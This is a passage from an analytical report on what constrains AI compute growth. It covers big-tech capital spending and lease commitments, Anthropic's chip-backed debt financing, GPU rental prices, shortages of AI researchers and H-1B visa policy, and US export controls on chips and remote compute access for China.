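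The same forecast expects China to have about 15% in 2031, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States. A government that wants more than its share can build data centres or rent American ones, but renting makes it dependent on American companies and rules.

### Cash, bonds and shares

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans changed.

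| Planned 2026 spending ($ billion) | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft had the money and was ready to spend it, but it cut its plan in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

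Until recently the four companies could easily pay for all this from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. In the first nine months of 2025 they invested $257 billion and brought in $402 billion. In the same months of 2026 they invested $497 billion and brought in $498 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Google and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same period of 2026.

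With little cash left over, the five hyperscalers are borrowing more. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian site LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $9.1 billion more in the third quarter than its operations brought in, the second such quarter in a row. It borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports.

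Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would bring in. The rating agency Moody's gave a slightly lower forecast in May, nearly $1 trillion for the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, according to Fortune (2026). The hyperscalers could probably borrow the $163 billion, which is about a sixth of what they bring in each year. But the shortfall would grow quickly if spending kept rising by half each year and income did not.

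### Leases that have not started

Hyperscalers also rent data centres that other companies build, and often sign the lease years before the building is ready. Under American accounting rules, such a lease stays off the balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building. Until then it appears only in a footnote, as the sum of all future payments.

Moody's counted $662 billion in lease commitments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). By August 2026 the total was $1.09 trillion (Reuters, 2026, *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*). Microsoft had $329 billion, Meta $279 billion, Oracle $260 billion, Amazon $137 billion and Alphabet $85 billion, though Amazon's figure includes warehouses and aircraft. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total from the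 November filings at about $1.3 trillion, twice the total 11 months earlier.

Adding these sums to the companies' debts would overstate what they owe, because the payments stretch over many years. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 15 years appears in the footnote as $15 billion. At 6% interest, those payments are worth about $9.7 billion today, which is roughly what the balance sheet would show once the lease began.

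The totals are too low in another respect, because they omit some guarantees that hyperscalers give landlords. AI hardware lasts four to six years, while data-centre leases have traditionally run for 10 to 15, so hyperscalers ask for short first terms with options to renew. In return, many landlords want a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the tenant leaves and the building has lost value. Meta signed leases worth $12.3 billion with guarantees that cover up to $28 billion of building value, and recorded no liability for the guarantees because it thought it was unlikely to pay out.

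Oracle is more exposed than the others. Its leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that its customers' contracts may not match them. At the end of May its borrowings were already 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

Data-centre rents seem to be rising. In June, the developer Applied Digital leased out 210 MW for 15 years for about $5.2 billion, and in November it leased out 150 MW for 18 years for $5.4 billion, according to CNA's *Applied Digital signs $5.4 billion AI data center lease with hyperscaler*. The yearly rent per megawatt was $1.65 million in the first lease and $2 million in the second, an increase of 21%. The longer lease may include more yearly rent rises, which would account for part of the difference.

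Suppliers and developers can use a long contract with a highly rated hyperscaler, such as a lease, to borrow from a bank before the hyperscaler has paid anything. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley analysis that found nearly $3 trillion of such commitments at seven companies, including $1.7 trillion to buy chips, memory and networking equipment. Customers could still try to renegotiate those contracts.

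### The Anthropic financing study

OpenAI and Anthropic do not have a hyperscaler's income or credit rating, so lenders have more reason to hesitate. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed much of the money in early 2026, before revenue jumped. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of how Anthropic raised so much therefore treats the deals as a test of whether investors will lend against expected growth.

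The study traces $49.7 billion of debt. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks are installed, so the outstanding debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize.

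The debt has three layers: A1, A2 and B. If there is not enough money to repay everyone, lenders in A1 and A2 get their money back before lenders in B.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Protected by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are sold, has promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on the first two layers. Borrowing through layer B costs 2.75 percentage points more than through A2. Because A2 is also repaid earlier, the promise accounts for at most that difference, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

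The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, lenders still charged 7.75% interest, probably because construction might run late and Google's guarantee is limited.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The lenders were relying heavily on Anthropic's growth, judging by a rough estimate of its yearly bill. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% takes $8.2 billion a year, and renting the data centres at Applied Digital's rates would add $2.4 to $2.9 billion. The total, about $11 billion, exceeds Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan. By May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion,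 more than four times the estimated bill.

The conclusion is convincing for the next year or two. It is weaker as a longer-term forecast, because one borrower that grew fivefold in months is little evidence of how lenders would treat a developer whose revenue disappoints. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW the same way through 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost close to $700 billion, and Broadcom's promise would have to grow to about $580 billion unless other suppliers shared it or lenders accepted less protection.

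Guarantees have grown quickly. Alphabet had guaranteed $48 billion of other companies' data-centre leases by the end of September, up from $16.9 billion in December, and had promised another $27.7 billion (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). The senior layers of Anthropic's debt had passed $70 billion by late August, according to the newsletter The Signal (2026).

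Nvidia has promised the most, up to $105 billion in guarantees for buildings that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) found in the filings that each guarantee begins only when its building is ready, that Nvidia expects the first to begin no earlier than the end of January 2028, and that Nvidia had paid nothing by November 2026. The weakness of supplier guarantees is that the supplier and the borrower depend on the same demand. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Nvidia would probably be selling fewer chips too.

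### Rental prices

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 they got more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and the autumn, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the figures, invests in AI companies and has a reason to publicise strong demand, though the data come from another firm, Ornn Data. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, so the memory shortage probably explains why its rent rose more.

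By late November it was unclear whether the rise in rental prices had ended. In the week to 28 November, the implied rental price of a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Price levels are harder to establish than their direction. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the $2.74 that customers paid. In China, a provider quoted a five-year H100 contract at only 3% less per month than another quote for one year, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The H100 dates from 2022, so the provider seems to expect customers to still want it in 2031, although nobody had yet signed the five-year contract.

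Rising chip rents mean customers want more chips than owners have free at that moment. The increase doesn't show whether memory, electricity or buildings caused the shortage. Hourly rentals are also a small part of the market, and a modest shortage can raise their price sharply without affecting companies that have long contracts.

Chip rents, like memory prices, could fall because supply grows or because demand weakens. Either way, owners would keep their existing chips running. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so it would be worth running even if its rent fell by 90%. Lenders would lose money first, because rents that low would not repay the loans, and orders for new chips would drop. Universities and small companies would then get cheap computing power for a while, as growth in the total supply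 slowed.

### Whether revenue will cover the spending

The case that AI companies can pay for computing power rests partly on their growing revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI. The cloud companies are also earning more from their customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion.

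Based on the Abilene figures, one gigawatt of computing power costs about $7 billion a year, including electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 GW between them and were earning roughly $9 billion a year per gigawatt. If they finish 2026 with the 10 to 12 GW that forecasters expect, they will need $70 billion to $85 billion a year for compute alone. Revenue at August's rate would cover that, but leave only $20 billion to $35 billion a year for staff, sales and the cloud companies' profit.

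Sceptics can point to how much the hyperscalers need to earn. The four are spending roughly $730 billion in 2026. To recover that over six years with an 8% return, they would need about $160 billion a year after running costs. Spending $1.16 trillion in 2027 would add $250 billion a year. These figures are somewhat too high, because buildings last longer than six years and some of the money goes on warehouses. But advertising and ordinary cloud services can't plausibly supply most of the increase, so AI customers would have to. Investors have already begun to worry. Alphabet's shares fell about 11% after its October results, even though its cloud business had just doubled.

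Revenue per gigawatt at OpenAI and Anthropic is the most useful figure to follow. If it stays above about $7 billion while their capacity triples, customers are paying for the compute. If it falls below that, investors are paying, and the build-out will continue only while they are willing to pay. The interest rate on debt without a supplier's guarantee, such as Anthropic's layer B, would show how willing they are. If that rate were well above 8.5%, or no lender would take that layer, financing would be limiting the growth of compute.

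## Are there enough researchers, engineers and electricians?

A company with money and chips still needs people to design its models and build its data centres. Employers have long complained that they can't find enough of either. These complaints alone are weak evidence of a shortage, because an employer with unfilled jobs may be offering too little pay, and employers benefit when more people compete for their jobs.

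### What counts as a shortage

Economists call it a labour shortage when, at current pay, employers want more workers than are able and willing to take the jobs. Pay would normally rise until supply met demand. But if demand keeps growing and training takes years, pay can rise every year without ending the shortage. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described this kind of shortage in 1959, when American companies were complaining about a lack of engineers.

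A simplified version of their argument shows how large the gap becomes. Let g be the number of extra workers that employers want each year if pay stays the same. Let c be the number of unfilled posts that one extra dollar of yearly pay removes, because some employers give up hiring and more people enter the occupation. Let k be the dollars by which employers raise yearly pay, each year, for every unfilled post. The gap then settles at

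unfilled posts = g / (c × k)

In a hypothetical occupation, employers want 1,000 more people each year, a $10,000 pay rise removes 1,000 vacancies, and employers raise pay by $5 a year for each vacancy. Then c, the number of vacancies removed per extra dollar of pay, is 0.1, and the gap settles at 2,000 vacancies even though pay rises by $10,000 every year. Slow training lowers c, which widens the gap.

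In an occupation with a real shortage, pay should rise faster than in similar jobs, posts should stay open, and demand should grow faster than the number of qualified people. According to IFP's *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025), computer and information research scientists, who develop new computing methods, show the strongest evidence of a shortage among the main technical AI occupations. Between 2015 and 2019 their number grew by 73% and their average pay rose by 27%, faster than software developers' pay.

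Those figures show strong demand, but they are weaker evidence that supply failed to respond, because an occupation can grow by nearly three-quarters in four years only if employers find new people quickly. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how tight the market became afterwards.

### How many AI researchers there are

Estimates of the American AI workforce differ by a factor of seven, mostly because they count different jobs. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, lists five estimates. The lowest, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is 40,300 computer and information research scientists in 2024. The highest, from the property company CBRE, is 285,235 AI jobs in the same year. The others are about 50,000, 90,000 and 101,000.

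None of these counts separates out the people who work on frontier models. There are probably only a few thousand of them, and the best known are offered far more than other AI workers. EIG puts the average pay of AI workers on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled staff, at $150,000 a year. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. Altman had some reason to exaggerate a rival's offers, but the Times report makes his figure more plausible.

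Offers on this scale do not by themselves show a shortage of researchers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Someone whose ideas let it do the same work with 1% less compute would save the company about $100 million a quarter. The more a company spends on chips, the more it can afford to pay the few people most likely to use them well, even if it has plenty of ordinary applicants.

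### Where the researchers come from

More than half of the American AI workforce is foreign-born, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Foreign-born workers mainly enter it through universities. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that international students made up 80% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences in 2023 (90,570 of 113,633). The foundation also found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 companies on a 2023 list of top American AI companies.

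Most of these students have historically stayed. CSET followed the careers of 2,000 people who had recently finished AI doctorates at American universities. About 90% took a first job in the United States, and more than 80% were still there five years later. The rate was above 90% for graduates from China and India and around 75% for Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China.

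CSET's data run only to about 2018, when China had fewer good AI jobs. According to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, much of China's best AI talent emerged after ChatGPT, mostly at Chinese technology giants and start-ups. Even if students who reach the United States still stay at the old rates, a growing share of strong Chinese researchers may never go there. China was also on course to produce nearly twice as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States in 2025, according to a forecast that IFP cites.

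American immigration rules affect where international graduates work as well as whether they stay. Universities can sponsor any number of H-1B workers, while companies share 85,000 new places a year and enter a lottery when applications exceed that number. More than 40% of American graduates who joined the private sector went to small companies, compared with fewer than 20% of international graduates, because small companies find sponsorship expensive and slow. Permanent residence takes even longer, around 50 years for an Indian with an AI doctorate according to one study that CSET cites. These rules probably hurt AI start-ups more than the largest developers, which can afford lawyers and several attempts at the lottery.

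In July 2026 the US government issued a rule that would have limited most foreign students to about four years in the country, which is less than many doctorates take. A judge in Massachusetts blocked it the day before it was due to take effect and struck it down on 16 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US court scraps Trump rule setting fixed stays for foreign students*. A day later another judge suspended guidance that had barred foreign students from internships their degree did not require. The government will probably appeal against the first ruling, according to *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026), a note by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

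### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B visa petitions, which had previously cost employers between $2,000 and $5,000 to file. According to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, the payment covers only petitions filed after 21 September 2025. Renewals and most people already in the country are exempt.

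Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. A federal court in Washington, D.C., upheld it, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had brought the case, appealed. The table gives the main events since then, from Munis (2026), *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee*; Raymond (2026), *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*; National Herald, *H-1B $100,000 fee case*; and Hindustan Times, *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*.

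| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June | A judge in Boston rules that the fee is a tax Congress never authorised |
| 24 July | An appeals court refuses to suspend that ruling |
| 18 September | Trump extends the fee to 21 September 2027 |
| 30 September | A judge in California also blocks the fee, including the extension |
| 9 October | The government appeals against the California ruling |
| October | Officials begin approving some petitions without the payment |

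By the end of November the government still could not collect the fee, but employers were not confident that this would last. Davies and Mochernak (2026), in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty*, found that schools were holding back from hiring abroad. The California court will hear the government's request to pause the case on 14 January 2027.

The H-1B fee sharply reduced hiring from abroad. New petitions for workers outside the country fell by 91%, from 13,823 to 1,212 over comparable periods, according to Financial Express' *DHS expects $8.8 billion from the H-1B fee*. Lottery entries fell by 38%, from 343,981 to 211,600. There were still two and a half times as many entries as visas available, so the fee probably changed who got visas more than how many were issued. Applicants already in the United States, including students finishing their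 degrees, faced fewer competitors.

Most new H-1B holders in AI would have been exempt from the $100,000 payment. EIG found that nearly four in five of them studied at American universities, compared with about half of all new H-1B holders.

A second proposal would remove the exemption. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a separate charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the yearly limit, wherever the worker lives. The department expects it to raise $8.8 billion a year, the amount 85,000 petitions would bring in. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates $2.6 billion, because it assumes that petitions would fall by the same 91%. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because employers could avoid the first fee by hiring someone already in the country but could not avoid the new one that way.

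### What the AI companies filed

Before an employer can petition for an H-1B worker, the Department of Labor has to certify an application that states the job and its pay. The department publishes these applications, so they give an early view of hiring. Business Today (2026) reports Business Insider's count of the applications certified for three AI companies in the first three months of each year.

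| Company | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 641 | 765 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 63 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 59 |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed far fewer applications than a year earlier. Munis concludes that the AI developers were willing to pay $100,000 per hire, while companies that hire by the thousand were not. It is plausible that the AI developers were willing to pay, but the filings do not prove it, because they include promotions and transfers as well as new hires. Nvidia had 765 applications certified in a single quarter, but the government approved only 563 of its petitions for new employment in all of fiscal year 2025. By September 2026, employers of every kind had made the $100,000 payment for only about 700 petitions.

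Labor condition applications are only loosely tied to visas. According to the Department of Labor's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q3* (2026), employers filed 426,659 of them in the nine months to June 2026, 8.8% fewer than a year earlier. These applications covered about 844,000 positions, roughly ten times the yearly limit on new H-1B visas for companies.

The fee is a minor expense for the developers themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic had paid it on all 122 applications in the table, the total would have been $12.2 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every three hours in the third quarter. A delay or a refusal could matter more, because the companies cannot always solve it with money.

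Counts of AI workers in the filings also depend heavily on the definition of AI work. The National Foundation for American Policy, which counted every software developer, found that more than 80% of the applications for new staff at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were for jobs connected to AI. Only 814 of the roughly 13,500 applications, or 6%, were for computer and information research scientists, the occupation in which IFP found signs of a shortage. EIG looked at job titles and small AI companies instead, and found about 1,040 AI workers among H-1B recipients in fiscal year 2024, or 1.1% of the total.

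### What visa limits do to companies

The visa lottery gives better evidence of scarcity than surveys of employers do, because chance decides which companies get the workers they asked for. Munis describes research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond which found that winning the lottery increased companies' employment and revenue between 2020 and 2023. Winners were also more likely to survive afterwards. The companies that lost evidently could not easily replace the workers they were refused. However, the research covers companies in general, and a frontier AI developer may have more ways around a refusal.

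Other studies compare periods before and after a change in the rules, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University summarises several of them. Agostina Brinatti studied a tightening of H-1B policy in 2017 and found that many of the workers it kept out joined Canadian companies. American computer scientists earned slightly more, but employment in the United States shrank as companies struggled to find specialists and faced new Canadian competition. Gaurav Khanna found a similar effect in the 1990s, when the promise of American jobs led many Indians to study computing. The visa limit kept thousands of them at home, and India overtook the United States in exports of IT services in the mid-2000s.

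Emigration can also help the home country. Marta Prato found that inventors in the European Union became more productive after a collaborator moved to the United States, apparently because the emigrant passed on new ideas. Visa limits may therefore slow research in more than one country.

The strongest argument against these findings is that companies use H-1B visas to hire cheaply. Harvard economist George Borjas estimates that H-1B workers earn 16% less than comparable Americans, which would fit poorly with a shortage. Michael Clemens of George Mason University estimates that they earn 6% more. Part of the dispute is about whom to compare them with, since many H-1B workers are early in their careers and a median salary includes people with 20 years' experience. Whichever estimate is right, AI workers on these visas earn 37% more than other H-1B holders, so the cheap-labour argument applies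 least to them.

### China's travel limits

China restricts the movement of its researchers by controlling who leaves. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had begun to require approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Beijing plans to extend the requirement to more people over time.

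Separate rules took effect on 15 September. They allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, leading academics and executives of state companies, and it now treats AI staff at private companies in a similar way.

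The limits are meant to stop knowledge from leaving, and in the short run they probably work. A researcher who needs permission to attend a conference is unlikely to get it for a job interview in California. But Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may now choose to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to restrict. If the limits drive out young engineers while keeping established ones, they would harm China more after several years than they do now.

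China is also trying to attract skilled workers. EIG reports that the government has announced a visa for foreign science and engineering graduates and has encouraged companies to offer shares and stock options to staff.

### Electricians, line workers and chip-factory staff

Data centres need electricians to wire them and line workers to connect them to the grid, and chip factories need technicians to install and maintain their machines. H-1B visas do little to fill these jobs, because they cover work that normally requires a degree. Martucci lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment, along with local opposition, as threats to even the largest companies' projects. Goldman Sachs named labour among the most common causes of data centre delays. The causes are hard to separate, because a shortage of either electricians or transformers leaves the other idle.

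OpenAI's Abilene campus had about 3,000 workers on site for about one gigawatt. At that rate, the 58 GW under construction in the United States would need roughly 174,000 workers at once, or about 2% of the country's construction workforce. If a third of them were electricians, that would be 58,000, about 7% of all American electricians. The real number is probably lower because many sites are at an early stage. Even so, a few very large campuses in thinly populated areas can use up the local supply of workers long before there is a national shortage.

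Training an electrician takes longer than building a data centre. An American apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so someone who starts in December 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031. A developer in a hurry therefore has to offer higher pay to draw workers from other building sites, which it can easily afford. If each of the 3,000 workers at Abilene cost $150,000 a year for two years, the total would be $900 million, less than 3% of the cost of the campus. Doubling everyone's pay would cost less than leaving the finished site idle for two months. As workers moved to data centres, electrical work on homes, factories and power lines would take longer, and delays to power lines would hold up data centres too.

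The best-documented delay from a staff shortage was at TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona. In July 2023 the company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people able to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan and overcame most of the shortage within about 18 months. The plant began volume production in late 2024.

TSMC can't repeat this without limit. It is now building and equipping about 20 factories at once, most of them in Taiwan, and they need the same technicians.

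Estimates of the future gap deserve more caution. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, forecast in 2023 that the industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. The forecast compares planned jobs with the number of graduates at current rates, so it leaves out the higher pay and extra training that a shortage would normally bring. The association was also seeking public money for training.

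### Hiring abroad, training and buying companies

Companies with offices abroad can place foreign graduates of American universities there if they can't hire the people they want at home, as the National Foundation for American Policy points out. Companies can also use visas outside the lottery, such as the O-1A for people of extraordinary ability, or hire someone who already holds an H-1B. Munis cites reports that companies used both of these visa routes to avoid the H-1B fee.

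Hiring abroad has a drawback for frontier developers, because staff need access to their best models and largest clusters. The US government can restrict foreigners' access to both, as some employees found after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

Buying a small company brings in a team that already works well together. In 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for a large minority stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired Scale's founder to lead Meta's AI work. Governments can also block such deals. China ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, and afterwards moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

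Training is slower than hiring, but it increases the total number of researchers, while most hiring only moves them between employers. Training works best for engineering, which a capable programmer can learn on the job and which AI agents increasingly do. Judgement about which experiments are worth running takes longer to learn. AI agents also lacked it when Kirgis and colleagues gave them whole research projects, so for several years it may be the skill that companies find hardest to hire for or automate.

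### Telling a shortage of staff from a shortage of chips

If a laboratory were short of people, some of its chips would stand idle or do unimportant work because nobody had good experiments ready. At OpenAI in August 2026, other projects soon took up most of the chips freed by its restrictions on Astra. This suggests that OpenAI was not short of people, though the evidence covers only one company in one month.

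A better test would compare research teams that got the people they had asked for in past visa lotteries with teams that lost them by chance. If the teams that lost made clearly slower progress with the same number of chips, a shortage of people limited their progress. If they made about the same progress, the limit was probably chips or ideas. Each frontier developer files so few applications that its results alone would be mostly noise, so several would have to combine their records.

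Pay is a cruder indicator of a staff shortage. If a developer's chip budget stopped growing but it still raised pay quickly for ordinary researchers while their posts stayed empty for months, a shortage would be the most likely reason, since larger compute budgets could not explain the rise. No developer has been in that position since 2023, because every leading company has been buying more chips and hiring more people at the same time.

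## Do limits on chip exports and rented compute slow China?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, which has plenty of engineers, data and electricity. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the American leaders, but it is hard to tell from this whether compute is what limits AI, because Chinese companies could rent abroad many of the chips they were not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict renting too, so the next two years should be a better test than the last four of whether a shortage of compute slows China.

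### Chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. BIS said they aimed to stop China from buying advanced AI chips and from making chips critical for military use. Nvidia kept selling to China by designing chips that fell just under the limits, and BIS kept tightening the limits. In October 2023 it replaced a limit on the speed of the links between chips with one on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese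 chip designers need as much as Nvidia does.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 rules. Both governments then changed their policies several times. The table draws on Alleyne's *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China* (2025), Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025) and Berliner Zeitung's *Huang-Rücktritt* (2026).

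| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bans sales of the H20 | – |
| July–August 2025 | Allows them in return for 15% of the revenue | Tells companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips |
| December 2025 | Announces sales of the better H200 for 25% of the revenue | Gives no clear answer |
| 2026 | Considers H200 licences case by case from January | Lets companies buy Nvidia chips only when strictly necessary |

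Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for a chip as good as the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended that presumption. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. TPP, the measure of chip power in US export rules, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 and H200 have the same processor, which does almost 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so both have a TPP just under 16,000. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is less than half a percent below the limit, while Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is over it.

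The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that, under the January policy, a seller may send China no more than half as much computing power, for each product, as it ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also check the companies that will use the chips remotely. Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China by May 2026, according to Semafor's *Nvidia’s Huang a ‘bargaining chip’ in China*, so these conditions had hardly been tested.

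The Atlantic Council could not tell whether Beijing had blocked the H20 to protect domestic chipmakers or to hold out for something better. Either way, part of the shortage in China since mid-2025 has been Beijing's choice. Export controls barely came up when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, attributed this to China's growing confidence in its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

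### How Chinese companies rented the chips

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there to train a model and bring it back to China. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* reports that the company first worked through a subsidiary in Singapore, then set up one in Malaysia because the parties thought a local company might attract less scrutiny.

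Larger companies did the same on a bigger scale. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies.

Renting computing power to Chinese companies was probably legal, but the 2023 rules left this unclear. They barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China without saying whether that included renting to one. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies might be a sign of prohibited military use, but it did not ban such training. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the US government may have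 left the route open deliberately, because this let it see what Chinese companies were doing, kept the business with American cloud companies, and allowed it to threaten to close the route later.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, appeared on 16 November and took effect on the 19th. It works mainly through hardware suppliers, which need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the conditions. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China, so using the subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia would no longer get around the rule.

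Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the rule either, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work or data over a network and operate as one pool. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that is training models for a Chinese company.

Suppliers have to check their customers and their customers' customers. A server maker selling to a Malaysian data centre must obtain the centre's records of who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the centre refuses or can't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, so the supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

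The controls also cover chips already in place. If a data centre starts selling capacity to Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will consider applications case by case but has not said what it will look for. It exempts compute used only to recommend products or content, such as videos on a social media feed, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

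Two other parts of the rule apply whether or not anyone rents the chips. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. The rule also makes it much harder for foreign chip factories to make advanced chips for Chinese designers. BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licensing that also covered model weights. Officials had never enforced it.

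### What 12 million TPP amounts to

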